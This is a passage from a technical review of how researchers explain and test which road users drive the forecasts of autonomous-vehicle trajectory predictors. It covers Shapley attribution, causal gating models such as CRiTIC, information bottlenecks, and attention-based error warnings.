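Game theory offers a way to divide that metre between the pedestrians. An agent's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the agents could be added to the scene. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ agents other than the focal one, and let $v(S)$ be how far the error falls, compared with a scene that has no other agents, when only the agents in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

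$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The term in brackets is what agent $i$ adds to a scene that already contains $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. With two pedestrians, there are only two orderings.

| Order of adding | Error reduction from the first pedestrian | Error reduction from the second pedestrian |
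| --- | --- | --- |
| First, then second | 1.0 m | 0 m |
| Second, then first | 0 m | 1.0 m |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |

The two values add up to the full metre, since Shapley values always add up to the total. Removing only one pedestrian from the full scene gives each a value of 0, for a total of 0 metres, and adding only one to the empty scene gives each a value of 1.0, for a total of 2 metres.

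However, a Shapley value doesn't show how much the error would change if one pedestrian were removed. Suppose instead that the error is 2.0 metres with neither pedestrian, 1.5 with either one and 1.0 with both. Each pedestrian's Shapley value is again 0.5 metres, but now removing one raises the error by 0.5 metres. Engineers still need the removal test to tell these cases apart.

The exact calculation takes one model run for every subset of agents, which means four runs for two pedestrians, 1,024 for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling. They draw a random order of the other agents, start with only the focal agent and the map, add the others one by one, and record the change in error at each step. Each order gives one measurement per agent, and the average over many orders approaches the Shapley value. With thirty agents, 200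 orders take about 6,000 runs, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. The estimate for an agent whose true contribution is close to zero can easily have the wrong sign, so studies that sort agents into helpful and harmful may misclassify it.

### What replaces an absent agent

According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), every removal-based method involves choosing how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. The first choice can change the answer considerably. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes three common options: replacing the missing input with a fixed value, with a value drawn at random from the dataset, or with one drawn to fit the inputs still present.

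Replacing a road user's data with fixed values can create unrealistic inputs, and a position has no obvious neutral value. Random replacements can be unrealistic too, since a pedestrian taken from another scene may walk through a parked car. Replacements that fit the rest of the scene avoid this, but they are hard to generate, and they give some credit to road users that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose a model uses only a lead car's track, and a van behind that car always brakes when it does. The van's track helps to reconstruct the lead car's, so the van gets some of the credit.

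It is usually better to leave the agent out of a forecasting model's input altogether. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed that blacking out pixels can bias the debugging of image classifiers, and that transformers allow a more natural way to remove part of an image, by dropping its tokens. Most forecasting models can likewise run with fewer agent tokens.

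In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied Shapley values to trajectory forecasts, which they say was a first. They removed neighbours by cutting their connections to the focal agent. They couldn't do the same with the focal agent's own past, so they compared it with the track of an agent that stands still. As a check, they replaced neighbours in basketball data with random players from other games, which led to the same conclusions but took more computation.

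Shapley values make the problem of unfamiliar scenes worse. They measure an agent's effect as agents are added to the scene in random order. On average, half of the other agents are still missing when a given agent is added, so many measurements come from roads much emptier than the real one.

### Early results: mostly the agent's own past

Makansi and colleagues studied forecasters published in 2020, including Trajectron++ and PECNet, and their own variant of Trajectron++. The variant has a separate connection to each neighbour, whereas the original merges all neighbours of one type. The team divided the negative log-likelihood among the road users. For PECNet, which doesn't output probabilities, they used minADE instead.

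To summarise how much a model gains from other agents, they defined a social interaction score. In each scene they take the largest contribution made by any neighbour, then average it over the scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{j} \phi_j\big]$$

The researchers use the largest contribution from any neighbour because interactions are rare, and an average over twenty bystanders would hide the effect of the one person who made the focal agent stop. They also added a random agent to each scene, taken from another scene or another moment, and calculated its contribution. For a robust model, that contribution should be near zero, and the contribution of real neighbours should be clearly higher.

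The focal agent's own past contributed by far the most to accuracy on three popular benchmarks: ETH-UCY (1,536 pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset (filmed over a university campus) and nuScenes. The social interaction score was close to zero on all three, and real neighbours contributed almost exactly as much as random ones. Removing every neighbour from Trajectron++ on nuScenes left its minADE unchanged at 0.49.

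The results were different on SportVU, a dataset of professional basketball games in which the movements of ten players and a ball constantly affect one another. Removing all neighbours raised minADE by 36% for Trajectron++ and by 57% for the new variant. Real neighbours also contributed much more than random ones. The same designs could therefore learn from interactions when the data contained enough of them. Makansi and colleagues concluded that the popular benchmarks were poorly suited to testing this ability.

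That finding describes the models and benchmarks of its time. The error of a newer forecaster such as MTR rises considerably on Waymo data when other agents are removed, as the 2026 results below show. The social interaction score also can't detect neighbours that make the forecast worse, because it keeps only the best neighbour in each scene. This limitation became important later.

Makansi and colleagues compare their method to Granger causality, a test from economics in which one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other. They note that this inference fails when something unobserved affects both. For example, if two cars in adjacent lanes stop for a traffic light that is missing from the model's input, the first car's braking helps predict the second car's stop. The first car then gets a positive Shapley value even though it didn't influence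 the second. A small value also doesn't prove that a road user had no influence, since the model may have failed to learn it.

### Helpful and harmful agents

In their April 2026 study, Jost and colleagues calculated each agent's contribution to the negative log-likelihood and found that many agents made the forecast worse. They call these Confounding Agents, and they call agents that improve the forecast Super Agents. They trained most models with five seeds each, but used three for BeTop, which forecasts two interacting agents together. They then compared forecasts made with all agents in the input, only the Super Agents, and none. The table gives the average minADE in metres, calculated over ten paths for the two nuScenes models.

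| Model | Dataset | No other agents | All agents | Helpful agents only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 |

For QEANet, adding all the agents to an empty scene reduced the error by 0.063 metres, and then removing the harmful ones reduced it by another 0.092. The harmful agents had therefore cancelled more than half of the helpful ones' contribution. For MTR, adding all the agents reduced the error by 0.193 metres, and removing the harmful ones reduced it by only another 0.005. The study's general conclusion, that helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel, fits QEANet much better than MTR or EDA.

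Several differences could explain this. nuScenes is a much smaller dataset, so models trained on it have more opportunity to learn accidental patterns. To limit computation, Jost and colleagues restricted this analysis of MTR and EDA to scenes with at most 24 agents, which leaves out the most crowded ones. They also selected the helpful agents by negative log-likelihood, while the table shows minADE, which ignores the mode probabilities, so the 0.005-metre figure may understate how much harmful agents worsen MTR's forecasts.

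Jost and colleagues also ran an insertion test on QEANet, adding agents from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error first fell and then rose. Part of this pattern comes from the sorting, which puts the agents that lower the error first and those that raise it last. The difference between training and validation scenes is more informative. The error rose much more on validation scenes, which the researchers take as a hint that the model had overfitted to irrelevant agents.

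### Selecting agents with the true future

Jost and colleagues point out that identifying the helpful agents requires knowing what actually happened next. They use the recording of a scene to decide which agents to keep, then score the forecast against the same recording. Selecting agents this way would improve the score somewhat even if the forecaster had no flaws.

A road user can count as harmful to a forecast even when the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. For example, a car approaching a junction is equally likely, without further information, to turn left or go straight. An oncoming car slows down, and in scenes like this the focal car turns left 80% of the time, so including the oncoming car in the input raises the forecast probability of a left turn from 0.5 to 0.8. The oncoming car counts as helpful in the four scenes out of five where the focal car turns left, but as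 harmful in the fifth, where the focal car goes straight, because including it lowered the probability of that outcome from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Input | Average negative log-likelihood of the manoeuvre |
| --- | --- |
| Without the oncoming car | 0.69 |
| With the oncoming car | 0.50 |
| With the oncoming car only where it helped | 0.32 |

In the invented forecaster, as in QEANet, keeping only the helpful agents gives the best score, and the extra gain is about as large as the gain from using other agents at all. No model could achieve the score of 0.32, though, because picking out the helpful agents requires knowing in advance which way the car will go. *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) gives the general rule that a single observation can be misleading about what happens, even though observations are never misleading on average.

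The 0.092 metres for QEANet therefore includes both the effect of the model's misuse of information about other agents and the benefit of choosing with hindsight. An engineer could estimate the benefit of hindsight by sampling a future from the model's own forecast, treating it as the truth, and repeating the analysis. If the model's probabilities were right, the recorded future would be like any other sample from the forecast, and the gain from selection would be about the same. A much larger gain with the real recordings would point to a fault in the model.

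Averaging is another way to remove the effect of hindsight. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduces SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's predictive power over a whole dataset. To use this approach on a forecaster, an engineer could choose a group of road users based only on the input, such as all parked cars more than 30 metres away, and average their contributions to the negative log-likelihood over many scenes. If the model's probabilities are correct, including the group can't make forecasts worse on average. If including it does make them worse, the model would do better to ignore those cars, and this finding doesn't depend on choosing them after seeing the outcome.

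### Explaining the error or explaining the forecast

An engineer can't calculate contributions to the error while the vehicle is driving, because nobody yet knows what the other road users will do. The engineer can instead calculate Shapley values for the forecast itself, such as the probability that a car will turn left. Chen and colleagues note that Shapley values can explain either a model's error or its prediction, and that most applications explain the prediction.

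In the misranked left turn, which received a probability of 0.05, an oncoming car might have a Shapley value of −0.25 for that probability, meaning that it lowered the probability by 0.25 on average. This value can be known before the forecast car turns, but the oncoming car's influence contributed to an error only if the forecast car then turns left. If it goes straight, the same influence improved the forecast. A warning system can therefore detect that one road user strongly affects a forecast, but not whether that road user makes the forecast worse. Sampled Shapley values would also be too slow for such a system.

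After a failure, engineers have the recording and can do both calculations. Attributing the error identifies the agents that made this forecast worse. Attributing the probability shows how those agents did so, which is closer to what engineers need to correct the model.

### Models that differ only in their seed

Jost and colleagues also checked whether models trained with different seeds agree on which agents help. For each agent they calculated the share of $M$ models in which it improved the forecast:

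$$r_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{agent } i \text{ helps model } j\big)$$

A value of 1 means that the agent improves every model's forecast, and 0 means that it worsens every model's forecast. If coin flips determined whether an agent helped or harmed each of five models, the result would be the same across all five for only one agent in sixteen. When the researchers ran one trained QEANet five times with different random numbers, most agents were consistently helpful or consistently harmful. Across five separately trained QEANets, the consistency was close to what coin flips would produce.

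Hindsight can't explain this result, because all five models were tested on the same recorded futures. In the junction example, the oncoming car would count as harmful in the same surprising scenes for every correctly trained model. The disagreement between models is therefore better evidence of a problem than the gain from keeping only the helpful agents.

However, the measure uses only the sign of each contribution, not its size. If a distant parked car improves one model's forecast by a millimetre and worsens another's by a millimetre, the two models count as disagreeing, even though the car barely affects either forecast. A scene with dozens of such cars will produce near-random agreement however well the models agree on the car in front. Repeating the comparison with only the agents whose contributions exceed some minimum size would show how much of the disagreement matters.

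The human labels in the CausalAgents benchmark mark agents that ought to matter to a forecast. For MTR, agents labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. Agents labelled non-causal matched the random baseline, as expected if they have little effect. Yet removing all agents other than the one being forecast raises MTR's error by more than a quarter, so some agents must help a great deal. A few agents can produce that benefit while most, including many that a human driver would watch, help about as often as they harm.

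A related study found the same kind of disagreement. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph neural networks on nuScenes to predict the self-driving car's next action, such as steering left at low speed, and kept the 32 whose performance was within 5% of the best. They used Shapley values to rank 45 features describing a relevant object's position and movement, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. W averaged 0.07, and 0.14 where the models had correctly identified the relevant object. The corresponding figures for a hundred simpler tree-based models were 0.32 and 0.40. The rankings agreed considerably more on the few most important features, so much of the disagreement concerned features that hardly mattered. The study ranked properties of an object rather than road users, and its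 models predicted actions rather than paths.

Outside driving, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separated the sources of randomness that a seed usually controls together. The study trained 100 models per setting and compared the explanations for pairs that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally led to less overlap between the highest-ranked features than changing the order of the training data or the random dropout of network units. The differences were smaller on images.

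*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that attention weights in binary classifiers also vary with the random seed, and that gradient-based explanations vary in much the same way. An attention plot from one forecaster may therefore look different after retraining with a different seed, even if the accuracy is the same.

If five models use the scene differently, faithful explanations of them should differ too, so disagreement alone doesn't make any one explanation wrong. To investigate a failure, the engineer has to explain the exact trained model that was running in the vehicle, because another model trained from the same design may have failed for a different reason or not at all. A general claim such as "this architecture relies on the lead car" needs evidence from several training seeds and many scenes. Pooled results can be much steadier than individual ones. In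 *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), most statistics calculated over many images stayed stable across seeds, although single attribution maps are known to vary.

Disagreement between seeds also makes it harder to check a repair. Suppose an engineer finds that a parked van caused a forecast error, adds training scenes with parked vans, and retrains the model. If the van no longer affects the forecast, the new scenes may have fixed the problem, or the effect may have disappeared by chance because the seed changed. To find out, the engineer has to train several models with the added scenes and several without them, then compare how often the van still affects the forecast in each group.

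## Can a model be trained to attend to the road users that matter?

An engineer who finds that a parked van disturbs a forecast can add training scenes with parked vans, or redesign the model so that it has to select which road users it bases its forecast on. If the selection were reliable, it could also serve as an explanation of the forecast.

### A gate on attention

Ahmadi and colleagues built such a forecaster, CRiTIC (for "causal trajectory prediction"), on top of MTR. In their motivating example, two cars move alike until they reach a junction, where one turns left. A model that relied on the similarity would predict that the turning car keeps following the other, and a self-driving vehicle that acted on this forecast could hit the turning car.

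CRiTIC first encodes each agent separately, so each token still represents one agent. In a causal discovery network, each token then collects messages from all the others, and a small network converts each pair of updated tokens into a link strength $A_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which controls how much agent $i$ can draw on agent $j$. The strengths vary continuously during training, with some added randomness, so that gradients can pass through them, but at inference a threshold sets each one to 0 or 1.

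Without further pressure, the network could simply link everyone to everyone. A sparsity penalty discourages this by comparing the link probability $q$ with a low target $p$ that the developers choose:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 0.1, the penalty is zero when a tenth of the pairs are linked and 0.51 when half are. CRiTIC also trains on a side task that hides some agents' features and reconstructs them from the linked agents, which rewards links that carry predictive information.

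The links then enter the attention step:

$$\text{CausalAttn} = (\Phi \odot A)\,V' + \alpha\,\big(\Phi \odot (J - A)\big)\,N$$

Here $\Phi$ contains the ordinary attention weights, $V'$ contains the normalised value vectors, $J$ is a matrix of ones, $N$ is a matrix of random noise, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. If agent $j$ has a link to agent $i$, its value vector enters the sum as usual. Otherwise, noise replaces the value vector. Attending to an unlinked agent therefore makes the forecast worse during training, so the network learns to avoid it. At inference, Ahmadi and colleagues set the noise scale $\alpha$ to zero, so an unlinked agent adds nothing to the sum.

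### What the robustness costs

Ahmadi and colleagues ran the CausalAgents test in which all agents labelled non-causal disappear from the scene. These are the results for models trained to forecast only the self-driving car:

| Model | Links kept | minADE | Average absolute change | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | no gate | 0.339 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
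| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |

CRiTIC's percentages look slightly better because its starting error is larger. As a share of MTR's starting error, the 9.9% would be 11.4%, still about half of MTR's figure.

The loss in accuracy depends on the comparison. Ahmadi and colleagues report a drop of less than 1% in mean average precision, and CRiTIC has a slightly lower minADE than MTR on Waymo's standard validation data. But the version that achieved the 9.9% has a minADE 15% higher than MTR's. CRiTIC also processes the map differently from MTR, so the fairest comparison is between CRiTIC with and without its discovery network, with both models trained on other agents as well. Adding the network raised minADE by 2.6% and cut the relative change from 23.6% to 15.4%.

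Ahmadi and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures. A "socially ignorant" model, with no links, would be 100% robust on this test because it never uses the deleted agents. They recommend using a safety analysis to settle the trade-off between robustness and the number of links. The table fits that warning, since the version with fewer links is both more robust and less accurate. Their robustness table covers only the deletion of non-causal agents, so it doesn't show whether the 4% version still reacts to a pedestrian in the car's path. Deleting the causal agents as well would test this. The same caution applies to *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark that masks non-causal agents in the most crowded scenes and treats an unchanged forecast as the ideal.

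The gate accounts for only part of the benefit. When the researchers opened every link in a trained CRiTIC, it was still more robust than the models they compared it with. They suspect that training with few links had already shifted the attention weights towards the linked agents.

They also checked the links against the human labels, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of linked agents that labellers had marked as causal, and recall is the share of causal agents that the network linked. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of causal agents, about 0.13 in this benchmark. CRiTIC scored 0.373, so its links agree with the labels much better than chance but are far from reproducing them. Ranking agents by distance would also beat 0.13, since causal agents tend to be closer, but the published tables don't include that baseline.

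CRiTIC also lost less accuracy than MTR in unfamiliar places. On the INTERACTION dataset, its average error was 0.20 metres higher in new settings than in familiar ones, against 0.28 for MTR. But most of that difference came from CRiTIC's higher error in the familiar settings (0.19 metres against 0.14). In the new ones, its average error was only slightly lower than MTR's (0.39 metres against 0.42), and the final error was the same for both models.

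### Compressing what the neighbours contribute

Jost and colleagues tried a different remedy for the harmful agents that they had found. Instead of cutting links, they added a module that compresses the encoded information about other agents before the model combines it with the lanes and the focal agent. They call it a conditional information bottleneck. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y; T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1; T \mid X_2)$$

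where $X_1$ is the information about surrounding agents, $X_2$ the focal agent's own history, $Y$ its future, and $T$ the compressed version of $X_1$. The quantity $I(a; b \mid c)$ measures how much $b$ reveals about $a$ to someone who already knows $c$. The objective therefore rewards $T$ for information about the future that the focal agent's history doesn't already supply, and charges for everything else that $T$ retains about the neighbours. The constant $\beta$ sets the price.

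Suppose the focal car has been braking for a second behind a lead car that is also braking. The focal car's history already suggests a stop, so the lead car's braking gets little credit. If the lead car has just begun to pull away, that is new information and worth attending to. The method uses no human labels.

For the two models trained on Waymo data, the averages over five seeds were:

| Model | minADE | Change after deleting non-causal agents | Change after deleting causal agents |
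| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 0.673 m | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 0.664 m | 11.6% | 58.1% |
| EDA | 0.654 m | 17.0% | 72.7% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 0.640 m | 14.8% | 65.6% |

Both models became more accurate and less sensitive to deletions. For MTR, the reductions in sensitivity are smaller than the standard deviation across the original model's seeds, so EDA provides the better evidence. Sensitivity to causal agents fell by nearly the same proportion as sensitivity to non-causal ones, so the forecasts did not become much more selective. For EDA, deleting causal agents had 4.3 times the effect of deleting non-causal ones before the change and 4.4 times afterwards.

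The attribution results support the same conclusion. The agents that helped still differed between separately trained models, and the number of causal agents that improved MTR's forecasts didn't rise. The causal agents that helped all five models did help more, as their average contribution to the negative log-likelihood went from about −0.5 to −3. Jost and colleagues also argue that the models used context more selectively, because the gap between forecasts with all agents and with none increased. But in their minADE figures, the gap shrank from 0.193 to 0.172 metres for MTR and hardly changed for EDA.

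Other designs gained less. LAformer and BeTop became less accurate, with minADE over ten paths rising from 0.948 to 0.985 metres for LAformer and from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop. QEANet improved, but by a similar amount when it was given no information about other agents, so better use of neighbours can't explain the gain. Jost and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't solve the core problem, because it gives the model no explicit way to tell causal agents from non-causal ones.

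More training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that driving models trained on more data were better at ignoring irrelevant agents. But they drove worse when all surrounding vehicles disappeared, which should have made driving easier.

### Three meanings of "causal"

CRiTIC's links and the human labels disagree partly because they refer to different things. CRiTIC builds on Granger causality, which counts something as a cause if it helps predict the outcome, and Jost and colleagues' bottleneck also rewards predictive usefulness. The other car in CRiTIC's motivating example may well count as a cause by this standard, because its track was a good predictor of the turning car's path until the junction.

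The CausalAgents labels record human judgement about who would influence a driver. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) instead measured influence by changing the scene. At a simulated T-junction, Autoware, an open-source driving system, planned a path on an empty road and then planned again with one car added. The measure of influence was the average distance between the two plans over five seconds. A car turning left at the junction shifted the plan by 6.1 metres. A car that stopped to give way shifted it by 0 metres, although an existing human-labelled dataset counts such a car as relevant.

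Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their measurement is more accurate than human labels. It is more accurate about what Autoware's plan depends on, but the labellers had to mark anything that could influence the driver, including a waiting car that might fail to give way. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) sorts objects into active, dormant and distractor instead of giving each a yes-or-no label, and the waiting car seems closest to dormant.

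Interventions can also disagree with one another. Lusvarghi and colleagues add cars to an empty road because removing one car at a time would miss two cars that each prevent the same left turn. But their method can miss a car that matters only when another is present. For example, if a parked van blocks the lane, an oncoming car can force the vehicle to wait before passing the van. The same oncoming car would have no effect if it were alone on the road.

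The three meanings come apart in ordinary traffic:

| Agent | Does its past improve the prediction? | Would a person call it relevant? | Would the driver act differently without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car in the next lane, braking for a red light that the model can't see | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Car that stops at the junction and gives way | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian for whom the car is already braking | Hardly, since the braking shows it | Yes | Yes |

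*Beyond Simulation* (2025) narrows the term further by defining a causal agent as one whose presence directly affects the self-driving car. That leaves out the indirect effects that Rahimi and colleagues measured, such as one pedestrian making another step aside. None of these definitions describes what a forecaster uses, and a forecaster can depend heavily on a car that is irrelevant in all three columns. To find out what it uses, an engineer has to change its input and see how the forecast changes.

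### Selecting inputs with a hard gate

A hard gate removes an input altogether, whereas a soft attention weight can be tiny without being zero. The rule behind a gate can be very simple. For example, *GContextFormer* keeps only neighbours within a set distance. *SparScene* (2025) connects two agents only if one can reach the other's lane within a limited number of steps through the road network, so two cars on either side of a median barrier get no link however close they are. Baden and colleagues' forecaster instead uses hand-written rules to adjust attention weights without cutting any links.

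Other gates are learned. *LANet* scores the connection between an agent and a map element from their relative position and heading, then drops connections that score below a learned threshold. The map elements have already exchanged information by then, so information from a dropped lane can still reach the agent through a neighbouring one.

*Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction* (Urano, Taketsugu and Ukita, 2025) uses a small network to score every pedestrian near the one being forecast. After training, the forecaster receives only those who score above 0.5. In one plotted scene, it received 9 of 36 people. The average error over the test data rose only from 0.376 to 0.377, while computation fell by about 8%.

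When Urano and colleagues trained the scoring network only to improve the forecast, every score went to 1 and no road user was dropped. To get a selection, they had to add a loss that rewards variation between the scores, which they acknowledge conflicts with accuracy. The selection therefore reflects the developers' decision to make the network leave some road users out, much as CRiTIC's links reflect the chosen value of $p$.

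A model that selects a few agents may still be influenced by the rest. *FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving model that picks the five neighbours most important to its plan. It computes their scores and features using a shared vector that mixes information from all agents, so the unselected agents can still affect the plan.

*CogSig-Mamba* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, divides the focal agent's five seconds of history into one-second windows and uses a gate to keep the three with the highest scores. It makes the strongest claim, describing the other two windows as "provably ignored". On Argoverse 2, erasing a selected window moved the predicted endpoint by 4.55 metres on average, compared with 0.46 metres for an unselected one.

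The model's equations don't support the word "provably". A vector that summarises the full history goes straight to the part of the network that outputs the paths, so a dropped window can still affect the forecast. The erasure test doesn't rule this out, because it blanks only the features that pass through the gate. The gate also almost always drops the two earliest seconds, so a fixed rule that keeps the last three might score about as well, but the preprint reports no such baseline. The model is less accurate than QCNet, an established forecaster, with a minADE of 0.908 metres against 0.718. Because the gate selects moments, it also can't show which road user mattered.

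### What a gate guarantees

If an input has no route to the output, it can't have influenced the forecast. No attention weight above zero offers that certainty, and the guarantee holds without any deletion test. But it requires a block on every route, including the one through the gate itself. Let $x$ be the scene and $S(x)$ the set of agents that the selector admits. The forecast is then

$$y = g\big(x_{S(x)},\, S(x)\big)$$

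where $x_{S(x)}$ is the data of the admitted agents. A blocked agent's data is missing from $x_{S(x)}$, but the selector read it when computing $S(x)$. Removing a blocked pedestrian could therefore change which other agents get in, and the forecast with them.

In CRiTIC, a blocked agent can still affect the forecast by this route and at least two others. The model computes the softmax over all agents before applying the links, so a blocked agent keeps its share of the attention weight and weakens the other agents' contributions. Deleting the agent would redistribute that share among the others. Information about a blocked agent can also travel through a third agent that is linked to both it and the agent it is blocked from. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the gate only for the encoder, but MTR's decoder attends to the agents again, so it would need its own gate.

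A selector can even pass on the answer through its choice of inputs. Suppose it detects an oncoming car that will make the focal car stop. It could admit one parked car when it expects a stop and a different one when it doesn't, and the forecaster could learn this code. The forecast would then depend on the oncoming car, but the list of admitted agents would show a parked car instead. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that a selector trained jointly with a predictor can encode the target this way, and that a penalty on the number of inputs can favour this encoding. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), adding noise to the selection helps but doesn't fix the underlying problem. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that such codes can achieve a lower training loss than the intended solution.

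No one appears to have checked whether trained forecasters do this. Urano and colleagues train the forecaster before the selector, which offers some protection because the two can't learn a shared code.

Passing a road user's track to the forecaster guarantees even less than excluding it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) questions the assumption that a predictor needs everything a selector passes to it. A cyclist's track may reach the forecaster and have no effect on the output, so the engineer still has to delete the cyclist and rerun the model to check.

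The gate can greatly reduce the computation that work requires. If the selection is held fixed and agents' data can reach the forecast only through the gate, only the admitted agents need testing. Exact Shapley values take 512 model runs for 9 agents, compared with about 69 billion for 36. Holding the selection fixed also separates the direct effect of an agent's data on the forecast from the effect of its presence on the selection.

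A distance limit comes closest to a complete block, because whether it keeps one car doesn't depend on any other. A rule that keeps the nearest 16 doesn't work this way, since removing one of them lets another in. But a distance limit also takes the least account of relevance, so it can exclude a fast oncoming lorry that a learned selector might have kept.

*CausalDrive* (2026) instead blocks direct input from other agents while it plans a nominal path for the self-driving car from the route, the map and the car's own state. A separate part of the model then adds corrections to account for those agents. An engineer can compare the two paths to see how much the other agents changed the plan, but not which of them did. Other agents can still affect the nominal path indirectly. For example, if the car is already braking for a pedestrian, the model plans the nominal path from that reduced speed.

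## Can attention patterns warn that a forecast will be wrong?

An attention map that fails the deletion tests could still serve as a warning if it looks different when the forecast is about to be wrong. Baden and colleagues found such a difference in a motion forecaster, but it was weak. Results are stronger for cars that steer by camera image, although the "attention maps" used there don't contain attention weights.

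### A rule for which neighbours matter

TPK opens with the scene mentioned earlier, in which HPTR attends to a car far behind the focal agent and barely to the one in front. Baden and colleagues consider this contrary to human reasoning. Plain HPTR has no layer in which agents attend directly to each other, so the plotted weights presumably come from a version with one added. In their experiments, Baden and colleagues add this layer as the last stage of the encoder.

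To define what sensible attention would look like, Baden and colleagues wrote a rule called DG-SFM, the directed-gradient social force model. It adapts an older model of pedestrians, in which people repel each other when they get too close. Each agent has an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in its direction of travel. Let $V(r_j, r_i, v_i)$ be the strength, at position $r_j$, of the personal space around an agent at $r_i$ with velocity $v_i$. The importance of neighbour $j$ to focal agent $i$ has two parts:

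$$\beta^A_{ij} = V(r_j, r_i, v_i), \qquad \beta^B_{ij} = V(r_i^*, r_j^*, v_j) - V(r_i, r_j, v_j)$$

$\beta^A$ is high when the neighbour is inside the focal agent's space, and $\beta^B$ is high when the focal agent is moving deeper into the neighbour's space. The starred positions are where the two agents would be one second later at constant velocity. A softmax over the neighbours turns a weighted sum of the two parts into scores $\beta_{ij}$ that sum to one, as attention weights do.

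The rule gives a high score to a car approaching fast from behind and a low score to a parked car that the focal agent has already passed. But it uses only positions and velocities, so an oncoming car behind a median barrier scores the same as it would with no barrier. None of the study's measures uses human ratings, so the claim that the rule matches human intuition rests on the rule's design and on example scenes.

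The researchers compared two ways of building the rule into attention. One multiplies each learned weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by the score and rescales the results to sum to one. The other uses a gate, a number $\sigma_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each neighbour:

$$\alpha^{\text{combined}}_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} + (1-\sigma_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}$$

With invented numbers for a scene like the opening example, and a gate of 0.5 throughout, the two methods give similar results:

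| Neighbour | Learned weight | Rule's score | After multiplying | After gating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car far behind | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Car in front | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Parked car | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The two methods differ more when the rule gives a neighbour a score near zero, because multiplying by that score erases whatever the network had learned about the neighbour. The gate avoids this, but the network could learn to set every gate to 1 and bypass the rule. Baden and colleagues therefore added a training loss that penalises differences between the combined weights and the scores. When this loss counted as much as the others, the model matched the rule almost perfectly at the expense of its forecasts, so they reduced the loss's weight to 0.1.

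A plot of the combined weights will look sensible partly because the weights include the rule, so looking sensible isn't evidence that the forecast depends on the car in front.

### What the correlations amount to

For each focal agent, Baden and colleagues measured how far attention departs from the rule:

$$\Delta\alpha_i = \frac{|\alpha_{i1} - \beta_{i1}| + \dots + |\alpha_{in} - \beta_{in}|}{n}$$

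where $n$ is the number of neighbours. For the learned weights in the table above, this is $(0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3$, or 0.47. They then correlated $\Delta\alpha$ with minADE over six paths on Argoverse 2. They also tried SKGACN, an existing score for pedestrians that uses distance, relative velocity and heading, and a score based on distance alone.

| How the score guided attention | Score | Correlation with minADE |
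| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | SKGACN | 0.03 |
| Not at all | DG-SFM | 0.13 |
| Multiplying | SKGACN | 0.14 |
| Gate and loss | SKGACN | 0.22 |
| Gate and loss | DG-SFM | 0.23 |
| Gate and loss | Distance alone | −0.13 |
| Gate and loss, final model | DG-SFM | 0.12 |

The final model also has layers that rule out physically impossible motion, and it trained for 30 epochs instead of 15.

Assuming a straight-line relationship, the square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variance, and the final model's 0.12 accounts for 1.4%. Baden and colleagues point out that the 0.13 without guidance is statistically significant, but this is not evidence that the signal is strong enough to use. A correlation of that size reaches significance with only about 230 independent scenes, and Argoverse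 2 has far more.

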